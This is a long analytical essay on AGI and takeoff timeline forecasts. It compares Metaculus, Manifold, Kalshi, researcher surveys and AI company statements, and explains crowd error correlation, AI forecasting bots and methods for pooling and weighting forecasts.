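Published forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human to far beyond human ability, often give shorter intervals than Metaculus. The scenario *AI 2027* has a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arriving within months of one another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power. It also describes two obstacles: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can be run, and each new generation of AI takes months to train.

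The platform median of 28 months is several times longer than these intervals, but it is measured from a much lower threshold. A system can meet the conditions for weak AGI without being useful as an AI researcher. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tracks a more demanding milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. If weak AGI arrived in September 2027, full automation of AI research followed 20 months later, and superintelligence came eight months after that, the Metaculus median and a takeoff of "months" would both be right.

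The distribution is wide enough to include nearly every published view. A quarter of the probability is on waits shorter than eight and a half months, which would be fast even compared with *AI 2027*, because the forecast counts from a less advanced AI. Another quarter is on waits of almost ten years or more. In July 2025, 12% was on waits of more than 50 years, including the possibility that superintelligence never arrives.

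## Whether the crowd is independent evidence

About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus' general AI question, but their median is much weaker evidence than 1,900 independent opinions would be. Trusting it assumes that forecasters try to be accurate, that their errors partly cancel when Metaculus combines them, and that the skill they have shown on resolved questions carries over to AGI. Most forecasters probably do try to be accurate, but their errors cancel much less than the size of the crowd suggests, and there is very little evidence that skill on short-range questions extends to AGI.

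### Whether forecasters try

Metaculus gives so few points for a correct AGI date that some forecasters may be careless. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, a study from the Metaculus Journal, found that across the whole site, the average forecast improves the community prediction but the average user makes it slightly worse. This can happen if good forecasters update more often than bad ones. For example, if one careful user enters 20 helpful forecasts and four careless users enter one harmful forecast each, 20 of the 24 forecasts help, but four of the five users make the prediction worse.

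Prize money doesn't obviously improve accuracy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The average was 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. The tournament's questions may have been harder, and many closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Still, forecasters competing for prizes did poorly on AI, so lack of effort is probably not the crowd's main weakness.

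### How many forecasters the crowd amounts to

Averaging works best when people make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's date misses the truth by an error with variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error with variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The crowd is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent forecasters, which is

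effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,900 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent forecasters. Suppose individual forecasters are typically wrong by ten years. The average of 1,900 forecasts would typically be wrong by about three months if their errors were independent, but by about five and a half years if the correlation were 0.3.

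Metaculus gives most of the weight to recent forecasts, which by itself reduces 1,900 forecasts to the equivalent of about 170 equally weighted ones. If the correlation between forecasts is 0.3, this weighting hardly matters, because the forecasts are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones with or without it.

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors on AGI dates until AGI arrives. The formula also applies to simple averages, while Metaculus merges whole probability curves. But under the formula, even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very low for people discussing the same subject on the same website, would make 1,900 forecasters equivalent to only 95 independent ones.

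Results on resolved questions are consistent with substantial correlation among forecasters. Prieto found that accuracy in the AI tournament didn't rise with the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* concludes that a forecast by ten people deserves about as much confidence as one by 30. With a correlation of 0.3, tripling the crowd from ten to 30 would raise the effective number of independent forecasters only from 2.7 to 3.1. These results could also arise because some events are close to coin flips, and no number of forecasters can improve the score on those.

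### Why forecasters make the same mistakes

The most obvious threat to independence is that anyone on the general AI question can see the community median before entering a date, and could be influenced by it. Rethink Priorities looked for herding on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions and found little, and no sign that it increases with the number of forecasters. A commenter on the forum version of the analysis, *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, disagrees, reporting that users tend to pick multiples of five and that they still favor the existing median after allowing for this.

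Forecasters also lose independence when they move their forecasts partway toward the crowd's, and a search for exact copies would miss this. For example, someone who privately expects AGI in 2040 might see a median of 2030 and enter 2035. Any estimate of how much this happens on the AGI questions would be a guess.

Shared reading can make a whole crowd wrong in the same direction. In a survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI notes that the survey form gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. The companies' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Scaling up the median forecast to match this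 higher starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the old figure explains less than half of the miss. Most of the rest came from a common assumption that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold.

Forecasters also depend on what AI laboratories choose to publish. Many respondents expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, the test of hacking skills, because a high score would attract scrutiny. This was one reason the median forecast was too low. Four other questions depended on the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models, and one was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. There is weaker evidence that company news moves the Metaculus AGI date. Andrews and Farboodi's bond study covered 30 major model releases, and the general AI date moved earlier at the time of 17 of them, about as many as expected by chance.

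People who are interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it. The AI Digest recruited survey respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for a similar milestone. The surveys were a year or more apart, but progress in that time is unlikely to explain a 17-year gap. Self-selection is also plausible on Metaculus, but nobody seems to have surveyed the people who forecast on its AGI questions.

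The groups of forecasters overlap. Eli Lifland, the Samotsvety co-founder who helped write *AI 2027*, took part in discussions of the AI Digest's results. Samotsvety shares many members with the superforecasters and the effective altruism movement. Ajeya Cotra, whose model Hadshar used to interpret the XPT forecasts, came third in the AI Digest survey. Open Philanthropy paid for the Metaculus tournament, Good Judgment's AGI review and the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. An earlier set of Metaculus AI questions, from 2019 and 2020, drew on both top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts.

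These links show that the groups share some members, funders and reading material, but not how many of Metaculus' 1,900 forecasters belong to the same circles or whether a funder influenced anyone's answer. Even so, agreement between these groups deserves less weight than agreement between unconnected groups. If two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.8, two matching forecasts are worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones. The closeness of Samotsvety's 2023 date to Metaculus' median is therefore only mildly reassuring.

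### Metaculus' record on AI questions

Metaculus published an analysis of its own record on AI questions in 2023. It covered about 24,000 forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with numerical or date answers.

| Type of question | Community prediction | Baseline | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Numerical or date | 0.096 | 0.172 | 44% |

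Lower scores are better. For numerical and date questions, the score is the average Brier score over every possible cutoff, such as "before 2024" or "before 2025". The baseline for yes-or-no questions always answers 50%, and the baseline for numerical and date questions spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range.

The sample is too small to show whether the crowd was excellent or mediocre on yes-or-no questions. Critics had described its performance as near chance, but its Brier score of 0.207 is about what a forecaster would get by correctly giving every event a 71% chance. When Metaculus simulated a world in which every community probability was exactly right, the crowd still did worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The result for numerical and date questions is firmer, since luck alone would produce it less than one time in a thousand.

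The analysis counted questions about laws, company strategies, funding and the popularity of research fields as AI questions, so much of the record has little bearing on forecasts of when machines will gain new abilities. A Metaculus researcher added in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions it got most wrong. Such overconfidence is worrying for AGI dates, where a lot depends on the tails of the forecast.

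In Prieto's tournament analysis, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators. These errors balanced out, so the tournament showed no overall bias.

The mistakes on computing power are less relevant than they look, because some of the questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. An earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Some of its questions drew few people. Those from a separate AI section of Metaculus typically had 12 predictions a quarter of the way through, compared with 39 for other questions.

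Most of these questions closed before ChatGPT or soon after it, and there appears to be no newer analysis of Metaculus' record on AI as a whole. The AI Digest survey is the best recent substitute, though its participants weren't a Metaculus crowd. Besides FrontierMath and Cybench, it covered three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
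| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |

These are good forecasts for a year ahead, but they don't show whose AGI date to believe. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason the forecasts don't settle the question is that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Someone who expects AI to pass every exam by 2028 may still think that useful office work is decades further off. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result in the XPT, where superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall despite their very different views on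 AGI.

Correlation also makes the track record weaker evidence of skill. A single advance in training methods can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks, so 69 resolved questions amount to fewer than 69 independent tests. If the errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.3, the formula makes the 69 questions equivalent to about three independent ones.

Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts see the repeated underestimates of AI since 2022 as "one big correlated failure". If they are right, forecasters were unlucky once, and the errors don't justify moving today's AGI dates earlier. Other experts suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates fails on AI, where reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data) has done better. If so, forecasters who still rely on base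 rates would be expecting AGI too late. The record is too short to show which explanation is right.

### AI forecasters

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it. The contest had hundreds of entrants and covered subjects such as oil prices, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on building data centers. According to Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone in Texas, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

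This was another case of forecasters underestimating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models wouldn't overtake its professional forecasters until mid-2027. That projection may still prove right, because the Cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and luck plays a large part in a single contest. An entry by the start-up Preseen finished third in the spring Cup but was about 40th partway through the summer.

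Other evidence also suggests that AI forecasters are good at short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts were from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the company's complaint that those superforecasters worked largely alone.

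The Cup shows almost nothing about long-range questions, because its horizon is four months. Over that period, a bot can gain an advantage over humans by reading more news and reacting sooner. Neither helps much with an event that may be ten years away and has never happened. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks humans still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

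The reliability of AI forecasters is especially doubtful on AI progress. In the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, but OpenAI claimed a solution in September. Telling an AI to assume faster progress doesn't fix this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what faster progress would imply.

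AI forecasters may also make the crowd's errors more correlated. Most of them run on models from the same few companies, and those models were trained on much of the same text. When Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040, one gave 7% and the other 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The answers could be similar because of sound reasoning or because of common sources, and three answers aren't enough to tell which.

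People are already consulting AI systems for forecasts. Riviere treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster. Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, but it has no obvious way to exclude a number that a person copied from a chatbot. If 500 people asked the same model when AGI will arrive and submitted its answers, these would look like 500 forecasts but contain little more information than one. How often people submit a chatbot's forecast as their own is unknown.

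### What a correlated crowd is still worth

A crowd whose errors are correlated can still be more accurate than most of its members. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, averaging a large crowd removes 70% of the variance and reduces the typical error by about 45%. The community prediction is therefore a better guess than a random Metaculus user's forecast, even if it is no better than the average of three or four independent forecasts.

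Agreement alone doesn't indicate error. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between people's *mistakes*, which can be low even when their forecasts are nearly identical. If a reliable test shows that AI has become much more capable, and every forecaster moves from 2040 to 2032 in response, all of their forecasts have become more accurate. Forecasters who ignored the test would be more independent, but their forecasts would be less useful.

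This is a good defense of the crowd's accuracy, but it doesn't make the crowd additional evidence for someone who has seen the same test result. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 33% chance, or odds of 1 to 2. The test doubles her odds, which brings her to 50%. She then sees that the Metaculus forecast has also risen and doubles her odds again, to 67%. If the crowd moved only because of the test, she has counted the test twice. A reader who had never heard of the test could reasonably rely on the crowd to take it into account.

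### Telling information from echo

Forecasters who see a market price can repeat it and look skilled. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

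One test is whether a forecaster does better than someone who just copies the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, applied this test to 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was demonstrably better after correction for multiple tests. The superforecasters' median and a system from the company Cassi AI came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

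A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still have information that the market's forecast doesn't reflect. Suppose the market is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and an AI by 12. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by about 9.5 points, so including the AI improves the forecast. At a correlation of 0.95, the average is typically wrong by almost 11 points, which is worse than the market's forecast alone.

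Studies that combine AI forecasts with market prices disagree. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that AI models in general add almost nothing to the price, while superforecasters add far more. That paper is unreviewed and comes from a little-known group. Its superforecaster result is also not fully independent confirmation of Dominus', because both use the same human forecasts from 2024.

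Good Judgment points out that before the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, its superforecasters held their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The outcome favors the superforecasters only slightly, because a 100% forecast gave the cut about 1.09 times the probability that a 92% forecast did. It would take many such cases to show that they knew something the market didn't.

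The same approach could work for AI questions on Metaculus. Researchers could predict the results from public trends and company announcements alone, then check whether adding the community prediction improves accuracy. If it doesn't, the crowd is mostly repeating the news. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) contains the kind of data this comparison needs. It lists forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies' systems together, and includes the AI systems' reasoning, so readers can look for cases where an AI relied on somebody else's forecast. The forecasts have different dates, though, and a later one may be more accurate only because the forecaster had seen more news.

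Metaculus could measure the effect of the visible median by hiding it from a random half of the people who open a new AI question. If those who can't see it give much more varied answers, some of the agreement in the published forecasts comes from copying. Metaculus could also use past forecasts on resolved AI questions to estimate how strongly its users' errors are correlated. That estimate would replace the guess of 0.3, at least for short-range questions.

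Long-range skill is harder to test, but researchers might be able to test AI forecasters without waiting decades. Developers already run their systems on past questions using only the information available at the time. In principle, a model trained only on text from before 2000 could forecast the technology of 2025, and researchers could score it the same day. They would have to make sure that its training data included no later text, and the result would measure an AI's skill at forecasting over 25 years, not that of Metaculus users.

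## Comparing and combining forecasts from platforms, surveys and insiders

The newest AGI forecasts range from 2027 to 2098, and people who work on AI gave both dates. Most of the range comes from differences in the questions asked. But groups that forecast nearly the same thing can disagree by more than a decade, and averaging their answers doesn't show who is right. The average also depends on the formula used and on how many of the forecasts rest on the same evidence.

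### The newest forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the group analyzed 1,580 responses. Together, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That date was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

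The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

Insiders are the people and companies building the most advanced AI, and their recent employees. The AI Futures Project is partly an insider because one of its leaders, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human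 researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the group's forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work.

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, knew of no other AI company with an official date. OpenAI has a target instead, an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

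| Group | Date asked | What has to happen | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI | 26 Oct 2026 | One system passes four modest tests | None | Median Sep 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 26 Oct 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and two exams, and builds a model car | None | Median Nov 2030 |
| Manifold | Apr 2026 | Same as Metaculus general AI | None | Mean 2036 |
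| Kalshi, OpenAI | 3 Apr 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | None | 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, any company | 8 Jun 2026 | A company announces AGI | None | 71% before 2030 |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | Same | Median 2047 |
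| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Dec 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | Median 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Dec 2024 | The same for every occupation | Same | Median 2098 |
| Cybernews survey | Oct 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | None | 47% of respondents say it exists or will within two years |
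| AI Futures Project, research | 10 Nov 2026 | AI can replace a company's human researchers | No deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, office work | 10 Nov 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | Presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | None stated | "Expected" by early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Nov 2026 or earlier | AI can do AI research | A target, not a forecast | Mar 2028 |

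### Tasks, occupations and office work

AI Impacts has shown how much a question's wording affects forecasts. It asked some participants when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In the latest survey, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Some people may think of priests or judges, whom the public might want to be human, but the question is only whether the machines *could* be built. Others may find it easier to imagine a machine passing one more test than a world in which no job needs a person. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

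The gap is shrinking. It was 105 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey, based on the occupation dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. But the remaining gap of 56 years is still too large to ignore, and quoting 2042 as "what AI researchers expect" means choosing the question wording that gives the earlier date.

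The form of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks some participants for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. In earlier rounds, participants given a year generally implied later dates than those given a probability. The headline date combines answers to both versions.

Other differences in the table are easier to explain. AI that replaces AI researchers needs no robot, so it could arrive in 2027 without contradicting the Metaculus date of 2030 for general AI. Kalshi's 71% is the probability of an announcement of AGI, not of AGI itself.

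Two of the groups did forecast similar milestones. LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's white-collar AI both have to do nearly all office work at least as well as very good professionals. Lifland and colleagues at the project put the chance of this before 2028 at 35% to 65%, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about 20% by 2039. LEAP asked its question half a year earlier and set a limit on the AI's cost, but those differences can explain only a small part of the gap, and the rest is disagreement about the future.

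The AI Impacts respondents also gave an earlier date than LEAP's experts, even though their milestone includes physical work and they answered 16 months before LEAP's experts did, both of which should have made their date later. This is most likely because LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers, though the two organizations also summarize the answers differently.

### When people gave their answers

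Years can pass between a survey and its publication. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presents 2047 as the result of a survey released "this month", but AI Impacts had collected the answers about two years earlier, in October 2023. As late as April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the latest result from a large survey. By then, researchers had already given AI Impacts the answers behind the 2042 date, but nobody outside the project could have known that.

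A gap of ten days between forecasts can matter as well. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's internal research, estimating that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its AI systems were helping with the work. Largely because of this report, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

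The Metaculus reading in the table is from ten days before METR's report, and the AI Futures forecast is from five days after it. A fairer comparison would use AI Futures' August forecast, in which Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Metaculus users may also have moved their dates after 5 November.

### Conditions attached to a forecast

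LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Metaculus curve has no such condition, so it is fairer to compare its median with LEAP's unconditional median, about 2057.

The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but companies were openly discussing one by late 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A headline that gave the 60% without its condition would wrongly imply that the forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not by then.

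### Medians of people, medians of curves and means

A survey can report the median of respondents' median dates for AGI, or it can combine their probability curves and report the median of the result. These methods can produce different dates from the same answers. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 40%. Two of them have median dates after 2040, so the median of the three dates is also after 2040. But the average of their probabilities is 60%, so the median of the averaged curve is before 2040.

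LEAP reports the median panelist's answers. Metaculus combines forecasters' probability distributions, and AI Impacts has traditionally done so too. AI Impacts' participants give only a few points each, so analysts have to estimate the rest of each distribution. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregating the distributions. Both steps require judgment, so two analysts could get different dates from the same answers.

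Means and medians can differ a lot when a few people give extreme answers. AI Impacts asked survey respondents how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3%, but the median was 10%.

The difference between a mean and a median may explain the whole gap between Metaculus and Manifold on the general AI question. In April 2026, Manifold showed an "expected" year of 2036, which is a mean. In June, the Metaculus median was about three years earlier, at February 2033, but the mean of the Metaculus curve is later than its median. That mean would also have been 2036 if the latest quarter of the probability fell on average in 2049 and the rest was spread evenly between the quartiles. The upper quartile was June 2041, so an average of 2049 for the dates beyond it is plausible, or even a little early.

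A forecast's *mode*, its single most likely date, is usually earlier than its median. In a post archived by Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared the group's old modes with its new medians. Their reports therefore overstated how far the group had moved its dates.

The Cybernews figure is a share of people, not a probability. The survey didn't measure how likely the other 53% of researchers considered AGI within two years, so they might think it quite likely or almost impossible.

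### Two formulas for pooling

Once forecasts refer to the same event, there are two common ways to pool them. The simpler is a weighted average of the probabilities,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where the weights add up to one. The other uses odds, o = p / (1 − p). It multiplies them together, each raised to the power of its weight, and converts the result back to a probability:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … , then p = o / (1 + o).

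With equal weights, the second formula is the geometric mean of odds, the method Lifland used for Samotsvety's 2022 forecast.

If one group gives AGI by 2030 a 45% chance and another gives it 5%, the ordinary average is 25%. Their odds are 0.818 and 0.053, and the geometric mean of those odds (the square root of their product) is 0.208, which converts to a probability of 0.208 / 1.208, or 17%. A reader who gives the first group twice the weight of the second would get 32% from the ordinary average and 25% from the geometric mean of the odds.

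The **ordinary average** is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the groups has the right model of AI progress but doesn't know which. If each is equally likely to be right, the overall chance is half of 45% plus half of 5%, or 25%. The ordinary average also gives the same answer whether people average the probability for the whole period or average the probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2029 separately and add the results, which isn't generally true of the geometric method.

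The **geometric mean of odds** handles news better than simple averaging because it gives the same result whether forecasts are combined before or after everyone's odds change by the same factor. Suppose a new result doubles everybody's odds. The two groups move to 62% and 9.5%, which average to 36%. But a reader who averaged the original forecasts to 25% and then doubled the odds would get 40%. The geometric mean gives 29% either way. It also has some support from resolved geopolitical questions. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a version adjusted to move the result further from 50% was more accurate on them than simple averaging.

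The drawback of the geometric method is that one very confident forecaster can largely override everyone else. If the second group says 0.1% instead of 5%, the ordinary average falls from 25% to just under 23%, but the geometric result falls from 17% to under 3%. This is reasonable if the group has strong evidence for its low number. But nobody has a long record of forecasting AGI, so a forecast of 0.1% is more likely to reflect overconfidence. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary average or to leave out the most extreme answers, as Lifland did.

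### Counting the same evidence twice

Both formulas give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is wrong if the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, and two forecasters then each make a separate discovery that justifies raising the forecast to 40%. Each discovery multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. Someone who knew both would multiply the odds by 36 and get 80%. If the two forecasters had read the same report instead, the right answer would still be 40%.

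Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that several of the best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress rely on the same evidence, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside those companies show much weaker performance on messy real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. If Naam is right, these forecasts will all turn out to be too early for the same reason, even though they look like separate opinions.

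The AI Futures Project has tried to rely less on this data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that using METR's task lengths had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Three months later, the biggest reason the group revised its dates was another METR product, the report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that many other people revised their dates after the same report. Treating each of those revisions as new evidence would count the report many times.

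A practical remedy is to group forecasts by their main source before averaging. If two forecasts of 60% both come from the METR report and a third forecast of 20% doesn't, a simple average is 47%. Averaging the first two into one forecast and then averaging that with the third gives 40%. Deciding which forecasts belong together requires judgment, but it is usually better than assuming they are all independent.

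### How much weight each group deserves

Insiders know things that other forecasters don't. METR found that the systems speeding up Anthropic's research were unreleased models, so nobody outside the company could have measured them. Employees who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive, though these were informal self-reports.

Insiders also have incentives to predict AGI soon. A short timeline helps a company attract investors and staff, and Anthropic made its forecast in a submission about government policy that argued for action. The value of such a forecast as evidence depends on how likely the company would have been to make it without believing it. If a company had a 90% chance of predicting imminent AGI when it believed this and a 60% chance when it didn't, hearing the prediction should multiply a listener's odds that the company believes it by 1.5.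 A listener who started at 30% should move to 39%.

The record of insiders' forecasts is mixed. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expected AI to write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, judged that this had not happened. Anthropic also never gave a clear probability for its AGI date. Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%, and gave the AGI forecast a 6% chance of coming true. He will count it as clearly wrong if, by July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, other scientific work done on computers, or most remote office jobs.

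But Greenblatt's own forecast looks too cautious now. He based it partly on a trend in which AI would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours in May. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, adds that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate. Mowshowitz argues that insiders had been saying this publicly for months and that outsiders should have believed them. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project had said it gave little weight to company researchers' claims, partly because many other researchers expected slower progress. That was sensible given the insiders' motives, but it probably made the group slow to revise its forecasts.

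Outside investigators with inside access can partly solve this problem. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and doesn't share the company's interest in raising money. It thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI. However, Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on that figure.

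Academic researchers have less to gain from a short timeline and understand the technology well, but most of them can't see unreleased models. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because it drew its invitations from venues where those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The difference could come from better information at the companies or from the kind of person who chooses to work there.

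Metaculus users and superforecasters have good records on questions other than AGI, which is a reason to trust how they weigh public evidence. But they have no access to private evidence, so their forecasts are likely to lag when the most important developments happen inside companies.

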